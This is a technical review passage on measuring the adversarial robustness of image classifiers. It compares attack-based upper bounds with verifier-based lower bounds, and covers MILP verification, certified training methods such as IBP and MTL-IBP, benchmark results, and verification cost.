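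Adversarial examples found by a verifier can also be added to those found by attacks. Mao and colleagues use AutoAttack to compute A for networks trained against attacks. For networks trained to be easy to verify, they combine PGD with the adversarial examples that MN-BaB finds during branch and bound, which they report is slightly stronger on such networks. Conversely, Ferrari and colleagues use attacks to help the verifier, running PGD on every image before attempting a proof. An image that PGD breaks cannot be proved robust, so the verifier can skip it and spend its time on the others.

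One risk of pooling proofs is that an unsound verifier can add false proofs to the pooled V. The total may then no longer be a lower bound, even if every other verifier is sound.

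## Where between the two numbers does the truth lie?

If a complete verifier settles every test image, the robust accuracy R is known exactly, and researchers can measure how far other methods' bounds for the same network were from it. The gap A − V is the sum of two parts, A − R and R − V. The first, which only a stronger attack can shrink, is the share of images that survived the attack although an adversarial example exists. The second, which only a tighter verifier can shrink, is the share of images that are robust but for which the verifier found no proof.

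Tjeng and colleagues report the first exact values of R for MNIST classifiers under the ℓ∞ norm. Other researchers had already published verified bounds for some of the same networks, so for those networks we can measure how far the verified bound falls below R and how far the attack bound sits above it.

### Writing a ReLU network as an integer program

Their verifier turns the question about one image into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a list of linear constraints on a set of unknowns, some of which must be whole numbers. The weighted sums in a network are already linear, and so is the limit of ε on each pixel. Only the ReLUs need a special encoding. Suppose the value z that enters a ReLU lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0, and call the output y. Tjeng and colleagues add one unknown, a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

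y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, which together with the first forces y = 0. The second constraint then requires z ≤ 0, so the neuron is off. If a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ z, which together with the second forces y = z. The first constraint then requires z ≥ 0, so the neuron is on. In both cases the remaining constraint holds because z lies between l and u. The encoding therefore allows exactly the ReLU's input-output pairs, whereas linear relaxation also allows some pairs that the ReLU never produces.

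The program's last constraint is that some wrong label must score higher than the true one. If the solver finds values that meet all the constraints, the pixel values among them form an adversarial example. If it shows that no such values exist, the network is robust at that image.

The solver itself uses branch and bound on the unknowns a. It first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program. Eliminating a from the last two constraints then gives

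y ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l),

which is the upper line that linear relaxation uses. For the two-neuron network of the previous section, this relaxed program gives the ceiling of 3. Fixing each a at 0 or 1 gives four cases, and the highest penalty in any of them is the exact maximum, 2.

Each unstable neuron adds an unknown that the solver may have to branch on, so the verifier first proves that as many neurons as it can are always on or always off. It starts with interval arithmetic, the calculation behind IBP, and solves linear programs for tighter limits only for neurons that the intervals leave unstable. It computes these limits only over the allowed alterations of the image being checked. When Tjeng and colleagues computed them over all valid images, the average time on one MNIST network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds per image. With the narrower region, about 121 of that network's 4,804 ReLUs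 were possibly unstable for an average image. For more than 95% of the images, the solver reached a result without branching.

### The first exact figures

That network, CNN-A, has two convolutional layers and a further layer of 100 units. Its certified training used Zico Kolter and Eric Wong's method, which relies on bounds from a linear program. With a radius of 0.1 and a limit of 1,200 seconds per image, the verifier settled all 10,000 MNIST test images in about ten hours on eight processors. The exact error was 4.38%, so R is 95.62%.

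PGD had found errors on 411 images, including the 189 that the network mislabels even when unaltered. The best earlier verifier had left 582 images without a proof, so the difference, 171 images, was unresolved. The exact verdicts show that 27 of these had adversarial examples that PGD missed and the other 144 were robust.

Tjeng and colleagues settled every test image for four more MNIST networks. Three have the CNN-A design, each trained for the larger radius at which it was tested. The fourth, MLP-B, has two hidden layers of 200 units and was trained against PGD. The table shows their error rates as accuracies. V is the best bound before their work, and A is the accuracy under PGD.

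| Network | ε | V | R | A | Verifier's part (R − V) | Attack's part (A − R) | Attack's share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A | 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% | 1.44 points | 0.27 points | 16% |
| CNN-A | 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% | 6.82 points | 1.14 points | 14% |
| CNN-A | 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% | 9.24 points | 3.09 points | 25% |
| CNN-A | 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% | 13.51 points | 9.76 points | 42% |
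| MLP-B | 0.1 | 84.59% | 90.26% | 90.97% | 5.67 points | 0.71 points | 11% |

In all five networks, the true robust accuracy was closer to the attack's upper bound than to the verifier's lower bound. PGD overstated it by at most slightly more than one percentage point at the two smaller radii, but by almost ten points at a radius of 0.4.

The last column depends on the verifier as well as the attack, because a loose verifier widens the gap and so reduces the attack's share of it. A measure that doesn't depend on the verifier is the percentage of images PGD missed among those that the network labels correctly but for which an adversarial example exists. For the CNN-A networks, PGD missed 11% at a radius of 0.1, 18% at 0.2, 21% at 0.3 and 43% at 0.4. For MLP-B, it missed 12%. PGD became steadily less reliable as the radius grew, but the share of the gap partly hides this trend between 0.1 and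 0.2.

The earlier verifier also had an advantage on the CNN-A networks, because they had been trained to minimise that verifier's own bound. Tjeng and colleagues tested incomplete verifiers on small MNIST networks that had not been trained this way, comparing the radius each verifier could prove with the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the best proven radius was on average less than half the true distance, and the gap was larger for deeper networks.

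### Networks that stayed partly open

On other networks, the solver ran out of time for some images, so R is known only to within a range. A narrow range still gives a good idea of how the earlier gap divides. CNN-B is a larger convolutional network with 48,064 ReLUs, and the residual network has 107,496. All four networks in this table had the same kind of certified training as CNN-A.

| Network | ε | Earlier V | Range for R | PGD accuracy | Attack's share of the gap |
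|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B, MNIST | 0.1 | 95.55% | 97.26–97.27% | 97.38% | 6–7% |
| CNN-B, MNIST | 0.3 | 58.02% | 75.81–75.88% | 80.30% | 20% |
| CNN-A, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 46.41% | 49.80–50.16% | 51.77% | 30–37% |
| Residual network, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 21.48% | 22.40–22.71% | 23.48% | 39–54% |

The attack accounts for a larger share of the gap on CIFAR-10, mainly because the verifier's part is small there. On the residual network, the gap was only two points, and PGD overestimated robust accuracy by about one point at most. That network's standard accuracy is only 27.07%, which left little room between the bounds.

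The bounds for one MNIST network, MLP-A, remained far apart. It has a single hidden layer of 500 units, far fewer than the residual network, and its training used a different verifier, based on semidefinite programming. At a radius of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found errors for 14.36% of the images and proved 69.19% robust. The solver timed out on the remaining 16.45%, so the error is between 14.36% and 30.81%.

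The semidefinite verifier had proved 372 of the images on which the solver timed out to be robust. Both methods are sound, so their proofs can be pooled. On a test set of 10,000, this lowers the upper limit on the error by 3.72 points, to 27.09%, and R then lies between 72.91% and 85.64%. PGD accuracy was 88.49% and the earlier V was 65.23%. Adversarial examples that the attack missed could account for anything from 12% to 67% of that gap, so even the pooled proofs do not show which of the two bounds is nearer to R.

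In a related experiment, Tjeng and colleagues zeroed the smallest 80% of the weights in MLP-A's first layer and the smallest 25% in its second, and rescaled the rest. Standard accuracy fell by only 0.04 points, but time-outs dropped to 3.23% of the images, and R for the thinned network was between 81.74% and 84.97%. If thinning changed robustness as little as it changed standard accuracy, R for the original network is near the top of its range. That assumption may be wrong, because the thinned network is a different function.

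Whether a verifier finds the exact robust accuracy also depends on its solver. For CNN-A at a radius of 0.1, the commercial solver Gurobi gave the exact value, 95.62%. With the same encoding, the free solver GLPK timed out on almost 4% of the images, so it gave only a range, 92.70% to 96.50%. The upper end of that range is looser than the bound from PGD.

### Adversarial examples near the edge of the radius

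Exact answers also show which adversarial examples an attack tends to miss. Tjeng and colleagues took the MNIST images that had an adversarial example within ε, grouped them by the distance to the nearest one in steps of 0.01, and counted how often PGD succeeded from a single random start. It almost always succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close to the original image, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached ε.

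Their explanation is that when the nearest adversarial example is much closer than ε, adversarial examples probably fill a good part of the allowed region, so many of PGD's starting points lead to one. When the nearest one is just inside the limit, there may be only a small pocket of them near the boundary, which few starting points lead to. PGD also succeeded less often on networks trained for larger radii, even when the nearest adversarial example was equally far away.

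Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could train a network so that as many images as possible have their nearest adversarial example just inside ε. The network would look robust under PGD, although its robust accuracy would be low.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) had already measured an attack's error directly as a distance. They started with an adversarial example from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. They then used the complete verifier Reluplex to check whether a closer example existed, repeating the check in a binary search until they knew the smallest distance to within 0.001. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) credits them with the first serious calculation of exact robustness, but notes that the method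 is slow and does not scale to large networks.

Carlini and colleagues tested a network with three layers of 24 neurons. For each of ten MNIST images and each of its nine wrong labels, they ran an exact search for the smallest change, measured in the ℓ∞ norm, that would produce that label. Of these 90 searches, 38 finished. In those, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. For a second version of the network, trained against PGD, 81 searches finished, and the averages were 0.211 and 0.193. For both versions, the exact search improved on the attack's distance by an average of 11.6%.

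Some errors were much larger than the average. In many instances, the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found, because gradient descent had stopped at a local minimum. Starting gradient descent from random nearby points did not help much. Starting it a small step from the original image towards the true nearest example did help, but an attacker would already need to know that example. The errors also clustered by image. For one image of a nine, the nearest adversarial examples for the various wrong labels were between 21% and 47% closer than those the attack had found. Trying other target labels therefore protects less against a bad result than it would if the errors were independent.

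If an attack overestimates the distance to adversarial examples, A can exceed R. The attack misses an image at radius ε if the nearest adversarial example is within ε but the nearest one the attack can find is farther away. Suppose an attack's distances are always 10% too long. At a radius of 0.1, it misses only the images whose true distance lies between about 0.091 and 0.1, so A − R is the share of test images in that band. The same attack can therefore be almost exact on one network and several percentage points off on another, depending on how many images fall in the band. This fits the sharp decline that Tjeng and colleagues observed near ε.

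Exact distances can also show whether a higher A reflects a more robust network or merely a less effective attack. Carlini and colleagues compared the 35 searches that finished on their network both with and without training against PGD. The training raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because these distances are exact, no future attack can undo this gain in robustness for those images and labels. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the nearest adversarial example moved closer, by 12.8% on average.

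### Three reasons why attacks fail

*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) identifies three reasons attacks fail that have nothing to do with robustness. All three were found in networks with ordinary training, where nobody had tried to obstruct an attack.

One reason an attack can fail is that the loss is close to zero, a weakness of cross-entropy that AutoAttack's second loss function avoids. Lee and Chandrakasan instead aimed the attack at the second most likely label, for which the loss is large. On a CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the values passing through it, this reduced accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10% at a radius of 4/255.

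Another is that ReLUs and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, have kinks where the gradient changes abruptly. A gradient computed at one point describes only the neurons that are active there, and a perturbation can switch others on. In one CIFAR-10 network, a single step of size 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLUs and changed the winning value in 20.6% of the pooling windows. Lee and Chandrakasan used smooth approximations of both functions to compute gradients, but still tested each altered image on the real network. This usually changed accuracy under PGD, which takes small steps, by about a percentage point or less. It mattered more for the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of the full size ε. On a network for street-number images, accuracy under that attack fell from 49.74% to 39.69%.

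The remaining cause is running the attack for too few steps. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a CIFAR-10 network with excessive weight decay, a penalty on large weights that they increased during training. After five steps of PGD under the ℓ2 norm, its accuracy was 7.11%, compared with 0.12% for the same design without the penalty. After 100 steps, the penalized network's accuracy was below 0.1%. The penalty meant the attack needed more steps, but it did not make the network robust. Choosing a starting direction in which the gradient changes quickly reduced the five-step accuracy to 4.82% with the same total computation, and a related method reduced it to 3.60%.

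These errors can reverse a comparison between networks. Under ordinary PGD, the widest of several CIFAR-10 networks appeared 10.14 points more robust than the narrowest. After corrections for the loss and the kinks, the difference was 0.41 points. The corrections mattered much less for a network trained against PGD, whose accuracy under attack fell from 65.58% to 64.82%.

To see how much of the gap these causes explain, Lee and Chandrakasan compared PGD with bounds from the integer-programming verifier on four networks with certified training. Tjeng and colleagues had already narrowed R to a small range for three of these networks, so their ranges can be compared with the results. Both versions of PGD used five random starts.

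| Network | ε | R | PGD | Corrected PGD | Still missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 0.4 | 52.40% | 54.96% | 54.09% | 1.69 points |
| MNIST-B | 0.3 | 75.81–75.88% | 78.96% | 77.35% | 1.47–1.54 points |
| CIFAR-A | 2/255 | 49.80–50.16% | 51.76% | 51.18% | 1.02–1.38 points |
| CIFAR-B | 8/255 | 22.40–22.71% | 23.49% | 22.86% | 0.15–0.46 points |

The corrections closed between 0.58 and 1.61 points of the gap between PGD and the verified bound, roughly a third to three fifths of it. Most of the improvement came from smoothing the kinks on the MNIST networks and from the larger loss on the CIFAR-10 networks. Something else accounts for the rest of the gap, and Lee and Chandrakasan acknowledge that their list of causes may be incomplete.

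MNIST-B is the network called CNN-B above, at a radius of 0.3. Its accuracy was 80.30% under the PGD of Tjeng and colleagues, 78.96% under the version with five starts and 77.35% with the corrections. As a result, the attack's share of the gap to the earlier verifier fell from 20% to 8%. How the gap divides therefore depends on the attack used, and a share measured with the PGD of 2017 is a poor guide to the share for a stronger attack.

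### Where verifiers run out of time

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) estimate each image's critical ε, the largest radius at which the network is provably robust. They run a complete verifier at a series of radii, increasing the radius after a proof and decreasing it after an adversarial example. If every run gives a result, the critical ε lies between two neighbouring values on their grid. If the verifier fails at some of the radii in between, a wider interval remains, and it is unknown whether the network is robust at the radii inside it.

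Bosman and colleagues tested 2,301 pairs of a network and an image, using twelve small MNIST networks with ordinary training and a limit of one hour per question. Failures left an interval of radii undecided in only 61 pairs, so the robust accuracy of these networks on the tested images is known closely at nearly every radius up to 0.4. Which network is more robust can depend on the radius. On correctly labelled training images, one network was robust for 100% at a radius of 0.012 and another for 93%, but at 0.04 the first had dropped to 49% and the second only to 66%.

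Larger networks, convolutional layers and training against attacks all made the results less complete. The table gives figures for test images. "Open" means at least one question between the largest proved radius and the smallest broken radius went unanswered. The last column gives the average distance between those two radii over the images with at least one answer.

| Network | Training | Open | No question answered | Average interval |
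|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Ordinary | 76% | 0% | 0.012 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Against PGD | 98% | 0% | 0.037 |
| Large convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 39% | 22% | 0.007 |
| Large convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Against PGD | 51% | 47% | 0.046 |
| Convolutional, traffic signs | Against PGD | 100% | 0% | 0.048 |

For the CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD, the average interval was 0.046, or nearly 12/255. The network was trained to withstand perturbations of up to 8/255, so the uncertainty about a typical image was larger than the training radius. The verifier returned no result for any query on 19% to 62% of images, depending on the CIFAR-10 network.

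Bosman and colleagues found that the verifier struggled most at radii close to the boundary between robust and non-robust. PGD also does worst when the nearest adversarial example lies just inside the radius. The images that remain unknown therefore include a disproportionate number whose critical ε is close to the radius. If PGD finds nine in ten of the existing adversarial examples among images that a verifier can settle, it may well find a smaller share among those the verifier cannot. The study cannot test this, because its adversarial examples come from the verifiers themselves and it reports no separate attack accuracy.

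### From small networks to large ones

The largest network whose robust accuracy Tjeng and colleagues determined exactly has 4,804 ReLUs. They came close on a network with more than 100,000, but its training had made it easy to verify. Of the five networks with exact results, only MLP-B was trained against an attack, and it has just 400 ReLUs, so any statement about where R lies for a large network trained only against attacks is an extrapolation.

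Three results suggest that R is nearer to A in such networks. R was nearer to A in every MNIST network that had both an exact answer and earlier bounds to compare it with, including the one trained against PGD. The correction experiments changed A by less than a percentage point on a larger network trained in a similar way. Incomplete verifiers also gave bounds further below the true value as networks became deeper, so the verifier's part of the gap probably grows with network size.

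The attack's share of the gap is harder to predict. PGD missed 11% of the vulnerable images on one CNN-A network and 43% on another of the same design, trained for a different radius. Small changes in training can hide adversarial examples from an attack without removing them, and later attacks broke many defences that had looked strong. A complete verifier reveals such failures on a small network, but on a large one they usually come to light only when a better attack finds what the first one missed. The attack's share could therefore grow with network size too, without anyone being able to measure it.

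## How wide is the gap for networks trained to be verified?

Certified training can make the gap very small. In CTBench, a benchmark by Mao and colleagues, six certified training methods left gaps of 0.01 to 3.28 percentage points on convolutional networks with more than 10 million parameters. When the same kind of network was trained only against attacks, V was close to zero.

### Training a network until loose bounds are tight

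The simplest form of certified training uses IBP. For each training image, IBP gives a lower limit m_i on the margin between the right label y and each wrong label i. The training loss is ordinary cross-entropy with these limits in place of the real margins:

L_IBP = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_i)), summed over the wrong labels i.

Every real margin within the radius is at or above the limit IBP computes for it, so L_IBP is at least as large as the true worst loss. Training can reduce L_IBP either by making the network more robust or by tightening IBP's limits.

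The two-neuron network from earlier shows the second effect on its own. If we put a weight w on the input x2, with w = 1 in the original network, then z1 = x1 + w·x2 and z2 = x1 − w·x2. For every w between 0 and 1, the largest penalty P an adversary can reach is 2, but IBP's ceiling is 2(1 + w).

| w | True maximum of P | IBP's ceiling | V from IBP | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 20% | 60% |
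| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 40% | 60% |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 60% | 60% |

For the input with c = 2.5, L_IBP falls from 1.70 at w = 1 to 0.47 at w = 0, so gradient descent on this loss shrinks w. The loss at the true worst point is 0.47 over this whole range, so training against a perfect attack would not change w, and IBP would still prove only 20%. But at w = 0 the network ignores x2, so it loses any information in x2 that helps to tell the labels apart on unaltered images.

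Mao and colleagues measure the effect in real networks as propagation tightness. They replace the network near an image with a linear function and divide the width of the best possible bounds by the width of IBP's bounds. A value near 1 means IBP is almost exact. Networks trained for larger radii had much higher tightness than those trained for smaller ones.

Another measure is the share of neurons that are unstable within the radius. Sampling altered images gives a lower bound on this share, and IBP gives an upper bound. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP for a radius of 2/255, the bounds were 0.97% and 1.26%. With so few unstable neurons, branch and bound has fewer neurons to split and an attack meets fewer of the kinks that make gradients misleading, so V and A both move closer to R.

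Training with a tighter verifier in the loss often produces worse networks. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to a less smooth loss surface, on which small changes in the weights can have abrupt effects. Even with IBP, researchers have to raise ε from 0 to its final value over many passes through the training set. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this took half of the 240 passes in the benchmark.

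### Losses that mix an attack with IBP

A pure IBP loss also penalises networks that are robust but hard for IBP to bound. More recent methods reduce this penalty by using an attack during training.

SABR, from 2023, first runs PGD to find a damaging image within the allowed radius ε. It then applies IBP to a box of radius λε around that image instead of to the whole allowed region. IBP's bounds are narrower on the smaller box, so the loss constrains the weights less. In the benchmark, λ was 0.4 for MNIST at ε = 0.1.

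MTL-IBP, from 2024, computes an attack loss and an IBP loss for each image and adds them with fixed weights:

L = (1 − τ)·L_PGD + τ·L_IBP.

L_PGD is a lower bound on the true worst loss and L_IBP is an upper bound, so the mixture can be above or below the true value. Setting τ = 0 gives ordinary adversarial training, and τ = 1 gives IBP training. For CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues gave the IBP loss far less weight at the smaller radius, trying values of τ from 0.01 to 0.05 at 2/255 and from 0.4 to 0.6 at 8/255.

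The SABR and MTL-IBP losses can be lower than the true worst loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. V is still a valid lower bound, because the verifier runs after training and does not use the training loss.

### The gaps in the benchmark

All networks in the benchmark have seven layers, and Mao and colleagues tuned each training method to maximise V. V comes from running MN-BaB with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and A comes from the adversarial examples found by PGD and MN-BaB. Each test set has 10,000 images, so one image is 0.01 percentage points.

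| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean accuracy | V | A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.87% | 98.26% | 98.27% | 0.01 |
| | SABR | 99.08% | 98.40% | 98.47% | 0.07 |
| | MTL-IBP | 99.18% | 98.37% | 98.44% | 0.07 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 98.54% | 93.80% | 94.30% | 0.50 |
| | SABR | 98.66% | 93.68% | 94.46% | 0.78 |
| | MTL-IBP | 98.74% | 93.90% | 94.55% | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 0.11 |
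| | SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% | 1.95 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% | 0.20 |
| | SABR | 52.71% | 35.34% | 36.11% | 0.77 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% | 0.61 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% | 19.82% | 19.84% | 0.02 |
| | SABR | 30.58% | 20.96% | 21.16% | 0.20 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% | 28.49% | 0.76 |

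TinyImageNet consists of small colour photographs in 200 classes. The other three methods in the benchmark had gaps of between 0.02 and 1.88 points.

For the IBP network on MNIST at 0.1, one image stayed unknown, so R is either 98.26% or 98.27%. The largest gap, for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, comes from 328 unknown images. In that network, the share of unstable neurons is between 1.53%, found by sampling, and 3.42%, the upper limit from IBP. This range is much wider than for the IBP network. Ranking the networks from all six methods at this radius by IBP's upper limit gives almost the same order as ranking them by gap.

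Networks trained with AD-CERT, a newer method, have gaps of similar size. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduces AD-CERT as a variant of MTL-IBP that replaces the true labels in the attack part of the loss with label probabilities from a teacher, a network of the same design that has already had adversarial training. The new network learns to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the original image. The IBP part of the loss is unchanged.

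| Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy | V | A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% | 98.55% | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | 94.64% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% | 31.14% | 2.95 |

These gaps are measured slightly differently from those in the benchmark. V comes from α,β-CROWN, with up to 400 seconds of branch and bound per image, and A comes from AutoAttack alone. The gap may therefore include images for which the verifier found an adversarial example that AutoAttack missed.

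AD-CERT's V is 0.08 to 0.67 points higher than that of the benchmark's MTL-IBP network in all five settings. On TinyImageNet, however, Kaulen and colleagues later tuned MTL-IBP more thoroughly and reached a V of 30.67%. It is still unclear which of these two networks is more robust, because AD-CERT's robust accuracy could be as high as 31.14%.

### The same networks under a weaker verifier

These small gaps depend on a complete verifier with a long time limit. Kaulen and colleagues retrained several networks with the settings from the original papers and verified them only with CROWN, without branch and bound. On CIFAR-10 they found the following:

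| Radius | Training | V from CROWN | A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 53.21% | 57.50% | 4.29 |
| | SABR | 46.29% | 64.06% | 17.77 |
| | MTL-IBP | 50.09% | 68.76% | 18.67 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 33.63% | 36.93% | 3.30 |
| | SABR | 34.47% | 38.77% | 4.30 |
| | MTL-IBP | 32.33% | 38.06% | 5.73 |

At 2/255, the IBP network has the highest V in this table and MTL-IBP has the highest A. The benchmark's complete verifier proved a robust accuracy over eight points higher for MTL-IBP than for IBP, although comparing only V would suggest that IBP produces the more robust network.

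The networks in the two tables are not identical, so training differences could account for a little of the change. The original MTL-IBP paper, whose results Kaulen and colleagues quote, gives a cleaner comparison. For a network with a clean accuracy of 80.11% at 2/255, replacing incomplete verification with complete verification raised V by almost 12 points, from 51.35% to 63.24%. At 8/255, V rose by only 0.80 points, from 34.64% to 35.44%. This difference is consistent with the weights in the loss. The IBP loss has enough weight at 8/255 to make the network easy to verify even with a loose verifier, whereas training at 2/255 leaves much of the verification to branch and bound.

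### A narrow gap does not mean a robust network

A network can have a narrow gap and still have a low R. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the IBP network's R lies between 55.99% and 56.10%, and the MTL-IBP network's between 64.41% and 67.69%. The second range is about 30 times as wide but lies entirely above the first. Even if all 328 of the MTL-IBP network's unknown images have adversarial examples, its R is at least 8.31 points higher. The same holds on TinyImageNet, by at least 7.89 points, and on MNIST at 0.1, by at least 0.10 points.

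On MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two ranges overlap, so the figures do not determine which network is more robust. Random variation between training runs adds to the doubt. When *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* repeated MTL-IBP training at 8/255 with three random seeds, V averaged 35.05% with a spread of 0.90 points, which is larger than the 0.13-point difference in V between IBP and MTL-IBP in the benchmark.

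A network with a smaller gap can be less robust. CROWN-IBP, another method in the benchmark, uses IBP for the early layers and CROWN for the final bound during training. At 8/255 its gap was 0.18 points, slightly less than IBP's 0.20, but its R lies between 32.59% and 32.77%, well below IBP's. In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every image a cat has no gap. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images of each class, so the classifier's clean accuracy, V, R and A are all 10%.

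A wide gap does not show that a network is less robust. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* compares AD-CERT with CC-DIST, which trains a network to classify correctly and to match a teacher network's internal features. With the same teacher and verifier at 2/255, the AD-CERT network had a V of 65.20% and an A of 68.38%, while the CC-DIST network had a V of 59.80% and an A of 69.97%. AD-CERT's range lies inside CC-DIST's, so either network could be the more robust one. The verifier proved robustness on more inputs for AD-CERT, which matters to a user who needs a guarantee.

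When the gap is narrow, A also limits what a better verifier could achieve. At 8/255, no sound verifier could raise V above 36.02% for the benchmark's MTL-IBP network, so further progress at this radius has to come from different networks.

The networks also tend to fail on the same images. For MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues counted 452 test images that MN-BaB could not certify for any of the six networks. If the networks failed independently, the expected number would be zero. No network had more than 78 images whose robustness was unknown, so each network mislabels, or has a known adversarial example for, at least 374 of the 452. Most of these failures are therefore real weaknesses in the networks rather than the result of a loose verifier.

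### The price in clean accuracy

Certified training makes networks worse at classifying unaltered images. With standard training, the benchmark's network has a clean accuracy of 99.50% on MNIST, 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet. Certified training lowers clean accuracy by about one point at most on MNIST, and by much more on the other two datasets.

| Dataset and radius | Points lost with IBP | Points lost with MTL-IBP |
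|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 23.78 | 12.45 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 42.76 | 36.99 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 21.19 | 11.99 |

At 8/255, the MTL-IBP network mislabels almost half of the unaltered test images, which alone keeps its robust accuracy below 55%.

MTL-IBP loses less clean accuracy because it gives IBP less weight, but too little weight makes networks hard to verify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* lowered the weight of the IBP loss in steps from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet. Clean accuracy and A rose throughout, while V rose at first and then fell sharply because the verifier could no longer prove robustness for many images. The gap widens quickly once V passes its peak, and researchers who tune for V stop near that peak.

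Some of the apparent loss of accuracy came from poor tuning. For each method, Kaulen and colleagues ran an automated search over training settings to find the networks with the best trade-offs between clean accuracy and V. The settings included the learning rate, the number of passes with a growing radius and the weights in the loss. They ran the search on the test set, a common practice in this literature that inflates the results.

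For CROWN-IBP at 2/255, one of the resulting networks had a clean accuracy of 76.33% and a V of 60.94%, compared with 67.60% and 57.11% in the benchmark. A SABR network reached 81.96% and 64.11%. At 8/255, however, the search raised V very little. For IBP, V stayed almost the same, at 35.35%, while clean accuracy rose from 48.51% to 50.98%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled since the first IBP training methods.

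### What the last few points cost

A complete verifier spends the most time on the images that make up the gap. If 3% of the images run until the time limit, they add 30 seconds to the average time per image when the limit is 1,000 seconds, and 3 seconds when it is 100 seconds.

Kaulen and colleagues measured how much time a shorter limit per image saves, using the ten best MTL-IBP networks from their search on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Verifying all ten with α,β-CROWN, with a high-end graphics processor dedicated to each run, took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. For SABR, the time fell from 1,585 to 227 hours. These are six- to seven-fold reductions, although they report more than ten-fold. On TinyImageNet they needed a limit of about 250 seconds, which cut the time for MTL-IBP from 208 to 119 hours.

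The shorter limits lowered V somewhat but picked out largely the same networks as the best ones. Kaulen and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should design training methods that make networks quick to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to prove robustness for a few more images. They add that the computation now required may restrict this research to groups with large computing resources. Quick verification is also useful in practice, because V covers only the test images and anyone who wants a proof for a new image has to run the verifier again. At 2/255, with the longer limit, this took an average of 47 seconds for the MTL-IBP networks and 7 seconds for the IBP networks.

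Kaulen and colleagues accept that published results still need long limits to reach the highest V, and they caution that a shorter limit may favour smaller networks. A verifier that uses very little compute can also rank networks badly. They compared the rankings by V from CROWN alone and from α,β-CROWN, using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. For the MTL-IBP networks, the correlation was 0.98 at 8/255 but only 0.33 at 2/255. These values are imprecise because each group has only ten to twelve networks, but they are consistent with complete verification helping more at the smaller radius.

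A limit of 100 seconds thus seems enough to choose between training settings on CIFAR-10, but CROWN alone does not seem enough at 2/255. A longer limit gives a better lower bound for reporting how robust a finished network is, and the researcher has to run that longer verification only once.

### Networks with a built-in bound

Other networks are easy to verify because of their architecture. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Both changes are usually measured in the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) build 1-Lipschitz networks.

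They do this layer by layer, because the constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. Their main building block is an orthogonal layer, which preserves the length of every input. It computes its weights from a matrix B that training can change freely, as long as its columns remain independent:

W = I − 2B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ.

W is orthogonal for every such B, so no training step can break the bound.

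The proof for an image then needs only the margin at the original image. The margin is the difference between two scores, so it changes by at most √2·L times the size of the alteration. The network is therefore robust within a radius of

margin / (√2·L).

With L = 1, an image with a margin of 0.3 is provably robust up to a radius of about 0.212, or 54/255. It counts towards V at a radius of 36/255 but not at 72/255. The check takes one run of the network, with no branch and bound.

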